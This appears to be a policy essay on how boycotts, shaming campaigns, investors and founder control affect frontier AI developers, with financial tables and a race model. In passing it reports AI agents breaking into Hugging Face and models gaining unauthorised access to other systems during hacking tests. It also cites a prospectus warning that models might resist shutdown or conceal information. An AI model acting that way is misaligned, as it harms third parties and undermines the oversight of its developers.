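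A company in a lawsuit may reasonably ask who is funding its opponent's allies, but it is much harder to see why answering that required a small group's correspondence about a state bill. The Verge's *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* reported that a judge was reconsidering how much evidence OpenAI could seek.

Whatever OpenAI intended, the orders hurt Johnston's group. Insurance brokers refused to cover The Midas Project after news of the subpoena spread, and an uninsured group takes a much bigger risk each time it names a company. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* lists the subpoenas among the things that have unsettled nonprofit leaders. The orders hurt OpenAI too. Current and former employees criticised its tactics in public, and the coverage brought Johnston far more attention than his petition against Cognition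 had. Campaigners can sometimes benefit from a company's overreaction, but a group with one employee may close before it does.

### What a short list makes easier

Having few targets also lets campaigners put all their effort into one company for months, and a win there covers a large part of the industry. Food campaigners have themselves shifted towards multinationals, where one pledge can reshape a whole supply chain. But they did so after years of smaller wins had given them staff, allies and a reputation, none of which AI campaigners can yet take for granted.

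A handful of AI developers is clearly easier to monitor than thousands of food companies, many of which stop reporting. The worst case is the Better Chicken Commitment, a set of welfare standards for chickens raised for meat. Of the companies that promised to meet it by 2025, 76% have published nothing about their progress. While still operating on its first $25,000, The Midas Project built a platform that tracks changes in AI companies' safety policies. Later groups have scored developers against their own promises.

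Half a dozen companies could also sign a single agreement, which would remove much of the fear of losing ground to rivals, but no shaming campaign has won such an agreement from frontier developers. It would need every leading company, so the last to sign could demand large concessions or keep the others from acting at all. Lawmakers do not need everyone's consent. When California enacted SB 53 in 2025, it applied to all the large developers it covered, whether or not they had wanted the rules. Encode's three staff had worked on that bill, and they got further with legislators than The Midas Project had with a petition.

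Campaigners might instead start with a demand that is cheap for a developer to meet and return later with a more expensive one. Food campaigns give limited support for this approach. Many groups that won cage-free pledges went on to ask for the Better Chicken Commitment, but companies had met only 6% of the Better Chicken pledges due by 2025. The commitment raises the cost of producing chicken by 6% to 22%, roughly similar to the increase that American egg producers expected from cage-free housing. But the campaign is newer, and the commitment requires five changes at once, including slower-growing breeds, while a cage-free pledge requires one.

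So far, having only a few targets seems to have helped campaigners check that companies keep their word, but not win concessions. The evidence on concessions is thin, because the only campaign built on the animal groups' model had almost no money and targeted a company outside the leading group. Nobody has yet run a well-funded campaign to get a single frontier developer to adopt one cheap, easily checked measure.

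## Revenue from businesses, and what a consumer boycott can reach

The QuitGPT boycott of OpenAI in February and March 2026 is the only mass consumer campaign that any frontier developer has faced. How much such a boycott can cost a developer depends on who its paying customers are, and many of them are companies.

### Who pays the developers

Anthropic published its prospectus, the document a company must file before selling shares to the public, on 26 October 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that about $13.1 billion of the company's $16.28 billion revenue in the first half of the year, or roughly 80%, came from enterprise customers who pay by usage. Rolfes (2026), an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, had estimated the same share in June in *Anthropic*. A profile by the research firm Sacra, also titled *Anthropic*,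 gives a similar split for the first nine months of 2026, with 79% from usage fees and 21% from subscriptions.

The 21% only approximates the consumer share, because companies also buy subscriptions for their staff and some individual programmers pay by usage. About 11,900 Anthropic customers each brought in at least $100,000 in the year to September, and together they supplied 74% of revenue. Almost no individual consumers spend that much, so about 26% is a firmer upper limit on the consumer share.

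OpenAI depends much more on consumers. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in November that business and consumer sales each made up about half of revenue, as the Chinese journalist 孙 reported in *曝OpenAI三季度收入突破670亿* (2026). She added that business revenue had doubled since the second quarter while consumer revenue had grown by 20%. Those growth rates fit the reported quarterly totals and imply that consumers supplied about 62% of revenue in the second quarter.

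| | Total revenue | From businesses | From consumers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, January to September 2026 | $33.2 billion | About $26.3 billion (usage fees) | At most about $6.9 billion (subscriptions, some of them for staff) |
| OpenAI, second quarter of 2026 | $6.7 billion | About $2.5 billion | About $4.2 billion |
| OpenAI, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | About $5 billion | About $5 billion |

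The share of OpenAI's revenue that comes from businesses would look larger under Anthropic's accounting. Anthropic counts the full value of sales made through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own cut of some partner sales, according to *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

Google is harder to classify because it builds its Gemini models into Search, its office software, Android phones and the Chrome browser, and also sells them to companies through its cloud business. Most of its money comes from advertising, so someone who gives up the Gemini app but keeps using Search costs Google very little.

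### What keeps a business buying

Anthropic has few of the long contracts that might protect a developer from public shaming. Kahn reports that many of its agreements let customers cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. At the end of September it had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, less than it had earned in the previous three months. The company has been trying to move large customers into multi-year deals with minimum payments by offering lower prices.

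Integration probably matters more. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs inside companies' compliance procedures and the automated systems they use to test and release software, so replacing it means rebuilding and rechecking them. Rolfes expects a lead on capability tests to last six to twelve months and switching costs to last longer.

He may overstate the lock-in. Sacra reports that companies often buy from both OpenAI and Anthropic and move work between them as new models come out. Businesses can evidently switch when they have a commercial reason. Spellbook, which makes contract review software, shifted much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product.

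Shame gives businesses only a weak reason to switch AI suppliers. A shopper who dislikes caged eggs can pick up a different box without asking anyone. An engineer at a company that uses OpenAI's models may dislike OpenAI's conduct, but she has to persuade a manager who answers for costs and deadlines. The company's customers usually can't see which model wrote its code or drafted its letters, so they won't reward it for switching.

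The fees are not much of an obstacle to switching AI suppliers. Half of the Fortune 500 pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year, according to *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026). In the third quarter, those payments came to less than 0.1% of the customers' total expenses. A company that wanted to switch as a gesture could afford to pay two suppliers during the move, but at present nobody outside the company would notice.

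### The boycott of ChatGPT

QuitGPT was an online campaign that urged people to stop using ChatGPT. It grew quickly after 27 February 2026, when Anthropic refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models and OpenAI made its own deal within hours. QuitGPT accused OpenAI of accepting terms that allowed mass surveillance and weapons that kill without human oversight. OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that the agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and required human responsibility for the use of force.

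The campaign soon claimed that more than 1.5 million people had taken action. As Farrant reported in *'Cancel ChatGPT'*, that total included people who cancelled subscriptions, shared boycott messages on social media or signed up on the campaign's website. Only the cancellations reduced OpenAI's revenue, and their number can't be worked out from the total.

The boycott could have cost OpenAI at most $90 million a quarter, if all 1.5 million actions had been cancellations of $20-a-month subscriptions. That is about 1.6% of its first-quarter revenue, which was about $5.7 billion judging by the second-quarter figure and reported growth of 17%. If one in ten actions was a cancellation, the loss was nearer 0.2%. For comparison, Anthropic estimated that its price cuts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

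The most visible result was that Anthropic's Claude reached first place in Apple's App Store over the weekend after the deal, pushing ChatGPT into second, according to *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Claude had already climbed from 42nd into the top ten, and stayed there, after Anthropic ran Super Bowl advertisements mocking OpenAI's plan to put ads in ChatGPT. On Google's Play store that Monday, Claude was fifth and ChatGPT was second.

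Free active users of Claude had grown by more than 60% since the start of the year, and daily sign-ups had quadrupled. That period included the Super Bowl advertisements as well as the boycott, and many of the new users may have kept their ChatGPT accounts. When a free user leaves ChatGPT, OpenAI loses no subscription revenue and saves some computing, but it loses a viewer for its advertisements and a possible future subscriber.

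OpenAI's later results show no lasting damage:

| Date | OpenAI's revenue and users |
|---|---|
| End of 2025 | Annualised revenue of $21.4 billion |
| End of February 2026 | Annualised revenue of $25 billion |
| Second quarter | Revenue up 17% to $6.7 billion |
| Third quarter | Revenue up nearly 50% to $10 billion, with about 22 million new paying users |
| End of September | Annualised revenue of about $50 billion, with close to 100 million paying users |

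The 17% looks weak for this industry, and it came straight after the boycott. In the same quarter, Anthropic's revenue grew by 144%. In April, Anthropic passed OpenAI in number of business customers for the first time, according to data from the payments company Ramp cited in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO*. Someone who believed the boycott worked could cite all of this as evidence.

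But Anthropic's revenue rose by $6.8 billion that quarter, mostly from companies paying by usage. If all 1.5 million people had taken out a $20-a-month Claude subscription, they would have supplied a little over 1% of the rise. OpenAI's recovery in the third quarter came from better models and lower prices, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

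The boycott may have done more through publicity than through lost sales. Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* reported that in the first week of March OpenAI was negotiating with the Pentagon again to add safeguards, after its first attempt had failed to reassure the public. That fits King's finding that damage to reputation seemed to matter more to boycotted companies than lost sales. The demand was also cheap to meet by this industry's standards, since the whole contract was worth up to $200 million and adding safeguards would cost much less than giving it up. Staff were another source of pressure. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a leaked memo that OpenAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms because it "cared about placating employees". He later apologised for the memo's tone, and as the head of a competitor he was not a neutral witness.

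QuitGPT is a poor test of whether a boycott could win safety measures, because it didn't ask for any, such as a published safety framework, outside testing, monitoring of OpenAI's agents or a slowdown. It objected to one military contract and told users to switch. About three dozen people came to a protest its organisers held at OpenAI's headquarters on 3 March. The protesters talked to Platformer's reporter about surveillance, the water that data centres use, billionaires, lost jobs and human extinction. Several already used Claude, so they had nothing to cancel. A company can't easily concede to such a group, because no single change would satisfy it.

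QuitGPT recommended that users switch to some small privacy-minded services, but also to Gemini and Claude. Google still had a contract with the Pentagon, and both Google and Anthropic train frontier models. Much of the money that left OpenAI would have gone to its closest rivals. That is a reasonable way to punish one company for signing a contract, but it would do almost nothing for a campaign to slow the whole industry's race to build more powerful AI.

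### Seed companies and supermarkets

Consumers can sometimes hurt companies that sell to other businesses. In the 1990s the American company Monsanto and its competitors began selling genetically modified (GM) soya and maize seed to farmers. Few shoppers would have known how to start a boycott of these companies. European activists nevertheless "managed to turn a major industry upside down", as the sociologist Rachel Schurman wrote in *Fighting "Frankenfoods"* (2004).

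Schurman argues that scholars of protest had paid too little attention to the industries that movements target. In her view, an industry's economic, organisational and cultural features can help or hinder a movement, and these features were a primary reason for the anti-biotech movement's success in Western Europe.

The chain of buyers was one such feature. Farmers sold to processors, processors sold to food manufacturers, and almost everything reached the public through a few large supermarket chains. These supermarkets sold many products under their own names and competed for the trust of shoppers, who were already nervous after the British outbreak of mad cow disease. In 1998 the British frozen-food chain Iceland took GM ingredients out of its own-brand products, and the bigger British chains followed in 1999. Dropping GM ingredients cost them little, because manufacturers could buy ordinary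 soya or use another oil. Farmers then had little reason to plant GM crops, because shops would refuse them.

Governments also helped close the European market to GM food. They stopped approving new GM crops from 1998 to 2004, and the European Union required labels on GM food. The same public anger drove both decisions, so it is hard to say how much of the closure the supermarkets achieved.

American campaigners used similar tactics and got much less. Their one clear success was with GM potatoes, which Monsanto stopped selling in 2001 after McDonald's and other large buyers turned away from them. But farmers now plant GM seed on more than 90% of American maize and soya land. Much of that crop becomes animal feed, oil or syrup, and for more than two decades federal rules did not require a label, so shoppers couldn't tell which products to refuse and retailers had no reason to fear a boycott.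 Potatoes were different because a few famous companies bought a large part of the crop to make one recognisable product.

Animal feed is an exception in Europe that supports this explanation. The campaign closed the market for GM ingredients that shoppers could see, but it mostly failed to keep GM crops out of feed. European farmers still give their animals large amounts of imported GM soya, and the law doesn't require a label on the resulting meat, milk or eggs.

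### Whether AI has a supermarket

The closest match is probably the cloud marketplaces, where companies buy AI models along with their other computing. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to Fried. Anthropic therefore reaches much of its market through three well-known companies.

The cloud marketplaces are weak indirect targets for any demand that would cut sales, because they have far more to lose than a supermarket did. A chain that dropped GM soya still sold the same biscuits. Amazon, Google and Microsoft collect a fee when someone buys Claude through them, earn more by renting Anthropic the computers that run it, and own shares in the company. They also sell competing models, so a marketplace that excluded Claude could keep some of the customers, but regulators and rivals might see the exclusion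 as an attempt to crush a competitor.

Campaigners could press the developers' largest customers instead. Anthropic's five biggest customers accounted for about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Around 250 customers pay it more than $10 million a year, according to its amended prospectus (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). A campaign could manage a list of that size, and some of the companies on it probably care a lot about their reputations. The accounting and consulting firm Deloitte, for instance, has made Claude available to more than 470,000 employees, and its business depends on clients trusting its judgment. The Humane League took this approach when it prompted Sodexo's university clients to ask for cage-free eggs.

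After Anthropic's refusal, the Pentagon gave military contractors six months to stop using the company's models, and the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin said it would comply. Anthropic's revenue still more than doubled in the next quarter, so losing a powerful group of buyers did not stop other companies from buying.

The bigger problem is that a bank's customers can't see which AI models it uses, whereas supermarkets gave in to campaigners because shoppers could check product labels. Campaigners would have to find out and publish which well-known companies use which models, and for what. Developers make this easier because they like to announce famous customers.

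The campaigners would also need to give the buyer something to ask for. Supermarkets could switch to unmodified soya, but a company that drops OpenAI will usually move to Anthropic or Google, which have the same underlying problem. A requirement that any developer could meet would avoid this. For example, Deloitte could ask its suppliers whether their monitors cover every internal test in which an agent might reach the internet, and whether an outsider has confirmed it. Asking would take Deloitte almost no effort, and a developer that already monitors its tests could answer in an afternoon.

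OpenAI also has advertisers, who dislike controversy and whom campaigners have organised before, against Facebook. At the end of August, its advertising business was less than 200 days old, had tens of thousands of advertisers and was bringing in $1 billion a year, according to 孙. But that was only about 2% of OpenAI's annualised revenue, so losing every advertiser would have cost the company about as much as the largest possible version of QuitGPT. An advertiser boycott would put more pressure on OpenAI if advertising grew faster than the rest of the business.

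### Reliability and liability

Business buyers might press for safety without any campaign. A company that lets an AI agent work on its files doesn't want the agent to delete them, leak them or lie about what it has done. If the agent does any of these, the company may have to explain itself to customers, regulators and a court. Some of what safety campaigners want, such as monitoring and honest reports of failures, would protect these buyers too.

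Buyers do seem to punish faults that affect them directly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, links Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter to problems with how its Fable model retains data, users' dislike of several Claude models, and a strong new rival from OpenAI. This is one commentator's reading, and he lists several causes, so it can't show how much the data problem contributed. Anthropic did consider that problem serious enough to discuss in its prospectus.

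The same quarter gives much better evidence of what buyers overlook. In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and in August and September the company slowed or stopped some of its most advanced work because of safety problems. OpenAI's business revenue doubled despite enormous news coverage of these events.

Some of that growth came from agreements customers had already made, and it might have been greater without the incidents. But it is hard to believe that many companies left because of the break-in. The agents had attacked someone else, so a customer could reasonably conclude that its own files were at no greater risk than before.

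Buyers' self-interest is a limited safeguard because a customer's contract and lawyers protect the customer. They don't protect a third party whose servers an agent attacks, or the public if a model helps someone build a weapon. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its models might resist shutdown or conceal information, and that liabilities from a catastrophe could exceed its insurance. Few buyers would pay more today to make such a catastrophe slightly less likely, since most of the loss would fall on other people.

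Business buyers worried most about cost in 2026. Axios reported a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consultancy Bain, which found that 40% had cut costs by less than 10% with AI. A consultant also told Axios that a client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a single month. Companies that feel overcharged look for cheaper models, and some of the cheapest are open-weight models from China. For example, the coding company Cursor built one of its models on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. If a safeguard raises the price or makes a model refuse more requests, these buyers will oppose it.

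Enforcing rules on customers can also cost a developer money. Anthropic estimates that customers who were breaking its usage policy or commercial terms supplied 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Some outside experts believe much of this came from distillation, in which a rival puts huge numbers of questions to a model to train its own on the answers. Anthropic has its own reasons to stop distillation, but a campaign that asked it to cut off every rule-breaking customer would be asking it to give up far more revenue than QuitGPT could have cost OpenAI in a year.

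## How investors' bets on advanced AI dampen reputational pressure

A campaign can also hurt a company by frightening its investors. If they sell, the share price falls, and the company finds it harder to raise money and to keep employees who own shares. This has worked against ordinary companies. But investors in AI developers are mostly paying for profits they hope to see years from now, and they can learn little about those profits from a protest this week.

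### What protests do to share prices

In 2007, Brayden King and Sarah Soule published a study of 342 protests against American companies, using a database compiled from the daily editions of *The New York Times* from 1962 to 1990. Labour was the most common issue, with 67 protests, followed by nuclear safety and the nuclear threat, with 38.

They measured abnormal returns, as King later did for boycotts, and estimated expected returns from 239 days of earlier share prices. They added up the daily abnormal returns from 20 days before the protest to 5 days after it, starting early because investors often hear about a protest in advance.

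On average, the shares ended about 1% below their expected level, a fall roughly 70% as large as the effect of a corporate acquisition. But 68 of the protests took place close to other important news about the company, such as layoffs or a lawsuit. Without those protests, the average fall was only 0.4%.

Protests about labour issues cost companies about 4 percentage points more than other protests, and those about consumer issues cost 5.6 points more. Each extra paragraph of coverage in the *Times* added a tenth of a point to the loss. Crowd size, the number of sponsoring groups and an accompanying boycott made no detectable difference. Companies that the newspaper had covered heavily in the previous year lost less, which King and Soule attribute to investors already knowing their faults.

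A campaign about the dangers of advanced AI does badly on both counts, because it concerns public safety rather than pay or faulty products, and the press already writes about the leading developers every day. A campaign about chatbots that harm children would be closer to the consumer protests that investors took most seriously.

### A value that lies mostly in the future

A simple formula shows why investors in an AI developer might shrug off a boycott:

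V = N + pW

V is the value of the company, and N is the value of its ordinary business. p is the chance that advanced AI brings the company a very large payoff, and W is the size of that payoff in today's money.

When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, the price implied a value of about $1.5 trillion. Suppose its ordinary business accounted for $300 billion of this, or between four and five times annualized third-quarter revenue. The other $1.2 trillion would then be pW, the probability of a payoff from advanced AI multiplied by its size, for example a 10% chance of $12 trillion.

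A boycott that cut the value of the ordinary business by 10% would remove $30 billion, or 2% of the company's value. A political shock such as a strict legal limit on training runs might cut p by a tenth, from 10% to 9%, which would remove $120 billion, or 8%. A boycott would have to destroy 40% of the ordinary business's value to do as much damage.

The comparison depends on N, the value of the ordinary business, which nobody can observe. If N were $1 trillion, the boycott would cost 6.7% and the political shock 3.3%. The two would do equal damage if N were half of V, the company's total value.

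The available evidence suggests N is well below half. PitchBook (2026) estimated that an earlier valuation of $965 billion would require revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue annualizes to $68 billion, so even the earlier investors were counting on revenue growing five to seven times. But some of that growth could come from selling the same kind of product to more companies, and a bad reputation could slow those sales, so N and pW are harder to separate than the formula implies.

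The same expectations raise the concession cost of any demand that could lower p, the chance of the big payoff. A three-month halt in training would cost a company of Anthropic's size about $8 billion in revenue in the next quarter. If investors thought the halt had cut p by a tenth, they would cut the company's valuation by fifteen times that amount. Publishing a safety framework or monitoring internal tests doesn't change p. These measures might even raise it, if investors believe that a serious accident would bring harsh regulation.

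Campaigners who warn that a company's AI may soon be too powerful to control are also telling investors that the potential payoff is enormous. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, describes the combination of enormous risk and enormous potential as in some ways Anthropic's main selling point. By contrast, accusing an egg producer of using cruel cages doesn't make the company more attractive to investors. Campaigners can avoid this problem by accusing an AI developer of carelessness, such as leaving monitors off a dangerous test, because that makes the company look badly run.

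### Anthropic's first two weeks on the stock market

On 19 November 2026, Anthropic became the first major AI lab to go public. It offered 980 million shares at $83 each and raised about $81 billion, the most ever raised in an initial public offering (IPO). According to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), the shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, 17% above the offer price. At the closing price, the company was worth roughly $1.75 trillion. The main American share indexes fell to seven-month lows the same day, according to Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026).

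The day before the IPO, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". On the day of the IPO, more than 100 people gathered outside the company's San Francisco headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design or train better versions of themselves. Pho (2026) reported in *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* that police arrested four people for blocking the doors.

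Police in New York arrested at least four more people at the Nasdaq exchange's site in Times Square. Stop Funding Billionaires, the group behind that protest, warned that insiders would cash out while index funds left working people's retirement savings exposed to any losses, according to *Multiple Arrests Reported at Anthropic's IPO* (Wilkins, 2026). Based on King and Soule's results, this complaint should worry investors more than a warning about superintelligence, since it concerns the people whose savings support the share price.

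The protesters outside Anthropic's offices could tell investors little that the company had not already told them. Risk factors took up 93 of the 335 pages in its prospectus, compared with 38 of more than 250 in that of SpaceX, the rocket and AI company that had gone public in June. Anthropic wrote that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*).

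Anthropic also warned in its IPO filing that an accident at any frontier developer could damage the whole industry's reputation and lead to a public backlash, and it mentioned local opposition to data centres. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company warned of "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" over its own stance on safety as well.

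Companies list almost every conceivable risk in a prospectus, partly because investors who were warned find it harder to sue, so the list is weak evidence that Anthropic's managers expected a backlash. But anyone who bought the shares could have read it first, and King and Soule's finding about heavily covered companies suggests that such buyers would not panic over a protest.

The share price moved violently over the next two weeks:

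| Date | Anthropic's shares | News that day |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November | Closed at $97.17, up 17% on the offer price | Protests in San Francisco and New York |
| 20 November | Down more than 10% | Sell-off in AI shares |
| 24 November | Down 9% in early trading, below $83 | Concern about a rival and an analyst's warning |
| 30 November | Closed at $106.45, up 15.9% | Anthropic's chief executive proposed federal oversight of AI |
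| 3 December | Up 8.3% to a record close | |

The falls in Anthropic's share price had little visible connection with its conduct. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn*, linked the second day's drop to a wider sell-off. Moadel (2026), in *Anthropic Tumbles 9%, Trades Below IPO Price Despite Canaccord's $135 Target*, suggested that buyers were hesitating because of an Nvidia-backed rival and a prominent analyst's warning. Shares in CoreWeave and Nebius, which rent out AI computing, fell by 8% the same day.

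Anthropic's shares touched $73.85 in the week of 23 November (AiSeek, *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing*, 2026). On 3 December they reached $122.14, valuing the company at close to $2.2 trillion (ABC Bourse, *Anthropic s'envole de plus de 9%*, 2026). The rise added about $870 billion to its value in under two weeks. Sales could not have changed nearly enough in that time to explain this, so most of the rise must have come from changing opinions about the future.

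The protests may still have had an effect. King and Soule's method needs 239 days of earlier prices, and Anthropic had none. The first-day jump may only mean that the bankers had set the offer price too low. An average protest effect of 1% would have cut the company's market value by $17.5 billion, slightly more than its third-quarter revenue. Nobody could have distinguished that drop from daily swings of around 10%.

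The rise on 30 November is relevant to demands for a slowdown because it came on the day Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a plan for compulsory testing, audits and limits on how quickly developers can build frontier models. The shares were up 11.4% when EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 11.4% Alongside CEO's Federal AI Proposal* (2026) appeared, and they rose further before the close, while the Nasdaq gained only 1.45%. The plan may have had nothing to do with the rise, since the shares had also gained about 11% on the previous trading day, but the proposal to limit the speed of development clearly did not scare investors. They may have doubted that Congress would pass it, or reasoned that a limit on every developer would leave Anthropic's chance of winning about the same.

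### Who can outvote the founders

Shareholders who are angry about a falling price can usually threaten to vote out the directors. At the leading AI developers they mostly cannot:

| Developer | Who holds control |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | A trust elects most of the board, and one share held by the co-founders' company carries 50.1% of the general vote |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, with about 61% of the votes in 2025 |
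| Alphabet, Google's parent | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, with just over half of the votes in 2025 |
| OpenAI | A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the board |

Anthropic has the most elaborate arrangement. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust that chooses a majority of the directors and whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company. On other matters put to a general vote, the founders' single share outweighs all the others combined, although it carries no right to profits. Ordinary shares have one vote each, and many of the company's strategic business partners hold non-voting shares. Weinberg and Pau (2026), in *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, reported in August that the founders' extra votes were meant to help insulate them from outside shareholders.

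Shareholders can still put proposals on the ballot at annual meetings, usually asking for a report or a change of policy. These proposals rarely bind the board, even when they pass. In February 2024 the American labour federation AFL-CIO asked Apple, which has no controlling shareholder, to report on its use of AI, and won 37.5% of the vote. Meta and Alphabet shareholders rejected every outside proposal at their 2025 meetings, including those on AI.

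Those results are a weaker guide to investors' views than they seem. If Zuckerberg votes his 61% against a proposal, it can get at most 39%, so a result of 20% means that about half of the other votes were in favour. Campaigners can publish that share, which is more embarrassing for a company than the official result. They had less chance to do so in 2026, because the US Securities and Exchange Commission announced in November 2025 that its staff would stop ruling on most disputes over which proposals companies may exclude, which made excluding them easier.

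Even without a controlling founder, shareholder pressure can take many years to work. In 1991 the restaurant chain Cracker Barrel dismissed gay employees under an explicit policy. King and Soule report that its shares fell 26% below their expected return in a single month, though there was no sign of lost sales. Shareholders then proposed an anti-discrimination resolution, but the company did not add sexual orientation to its non-discrimination policy until 2002, after a majority of votes had backed the resolution.

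Founder control can also help campaigners, because investors could press Anthropic to cut back on safety as easily as to improve it. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic's safety mission under new pressure* anticipates "brutal" quarterly calls with shareholders upset that rivals have pulled ahead. The control that lets founders ignore a campaign would also make it hard for shareholders to force them to drop a costly safety measure they had agreed to.

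### Why developers still need investors

Voting control does not give a company the money it needs for computers. Anthropic's October prospectus listed about $750 billion in computing commitments, more than nine times what it raised by selling shares at the offer price. Spread evenly over ten years, the commitments would come to $75 billion a year, more than the company's annual revenue at the third-quarter rate. Some contracts require minimum payments regardless of customer demand. Missing certain payments could also trigger defaults on other agreements, as Mills notes, and endanger the company's access to computers.

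The main danger for Anthropic is that investors might refuse to provide more money on any reasonable terms just when large payments fall due. A lower share price alone would be a small problem. To raise $100 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, Anthropic would have to sell about 6.7% of itself. After an 8% fall, it would have to sell about 7.2%, which would cost existing shareholders roughly $8 billion.

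Lenders may be a weak indirect target for campaigns because other companies protect them from much of the risk. One investment vehicle bought Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic. It has about $35 billion of debt, of which the chipmaker Broadcom guarantees $29 billion, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, an investors' newsletter from capefearadvisors. Most of those lenders will consider Broadcom's finances before Anthropic's reputation. Anthropic can also leave some commitments early, including its $1.25 billion-a-month computing deal with SpaceX, which either side can cancel on 90 days' notice.

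These commitments also make it more expensive to stop training, because the developer still has to pay for its machines. The developer loses less if it can use them for other work, as OpenAI did when it moved computing capacity from Astra to other models in August.

The Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island is a rare case of protest helping to end a large bet on a dangerous technology. Most people supported the plant when the Long Island Lighting Company first planned it. Opinion changed after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and protesters turned a debate about energy into one about safety and evacuation. King and Soule write that investors lost confidence and costs rose until the company gave up. In terms of the formula, protesters and local officials had cut p to zero. But the accident helped them, and the plant needed a licence to operate, whereas American AI developers do not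 need one to train a model.

The events of November 2023 at OpenAI showed that those who supply a company's money and computing can influence it without a vote. OpenAI's nonprofit board, which had full legal control, dismissed Sam Altman. Microsoft, the company's main backer, offered to hire him and any colleagues who wanted to follow, and most of the staff threatened to leave. The board took him back within five days. In this case, financial dependence worked against the people who said they were protecting the company's mission. It also showed that a board with legal control cannot hold out for long without money and staff.

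OpenAI plans to go public in 2027, according to Stan, and a company probably cares most about investors' doubts in the months before it sells shares. Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, answered questions from would-be investors in San Francisco before the prospectus came out, Gizmodo reported. The statement against Anthropic appeared only a day before trading began, too late for most large buyers to raise it. Months before OpenAI's offering, campaigners could ask pension funds to put to the company the same question about monitoring that a customer like Deloitte could ask. OpenAI would find it awkward to refuse to answer while trying to sell them shares.

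## Winner-take-all payoffs and what lab leaders believe about the race

Investors in AI developers are betting on a very large payoff from advanced AI. Many of the developers' leaders also expect this payoff and fear that a less careful rival will reach it first. Leaders who think this way have a strong reason to refuse any demand that slows their company down, and they can argue that refusing is the responsible choice.

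### A race between two teams

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute turned this fear into a small mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum µ, then chooses its safety precautions s, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

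Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Skill mostly decides the race when µ is large, but a team can win by skimping on safety when µ is small.

Suppose there are two teams, µ and e are both 1, and neither team knows how capable it or its rival is. If both set their precautions at s = 0.8, each wins half the time and expects a payoff of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. A team that cuts its precautions to 0.79 wins about 51% of the time, which raises its payoff to 0.403. The rival has the same reason to cut, so both keep cutting until s = 0.5, where the risk of disaster is 50%. Another cut would lower a team's payoff, because 0.51 × 0.49 is slightly less than 0.5 × 0.5. With n teams, they stop at s = µ/(en), up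 to a maximum of 1.

Knowledge changes the result. If each team knows only its own capability, the weak ones gamble. If everyone knows everything, the strongest team always wins, and it takes only as many precautions as its lead allows. Its safety is its lead over the second team divided by e. Putting numbers into the model's formulas gives these risks of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
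|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, µ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two friendlier teams, µ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, µ = 1, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, skill matters more, µ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Enmity between teams makes a disaster more likely, and adding teams usually does too. The exception is a race that depends heavily on skill and in which each team knows only its own strength. In that case, adding teams makes it more likely that the winner is strong enough not to gamble. Today's developers are probably closest to the last column, because they can test each other's released models.

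Armstrong and colleagues assume that the teams choose at the same time, but a successful shaming campaign would make one team choose first, in public. In the first row of the table, the teams have no knowledge of capabilities. If campaigners persuaded one of those teams to adopt full precautions while its rival stayed at 0.5, the careful team would win only one race in eight. Its expected payoff would halve, and the risk of disaster would fall only from 50% to 44%.

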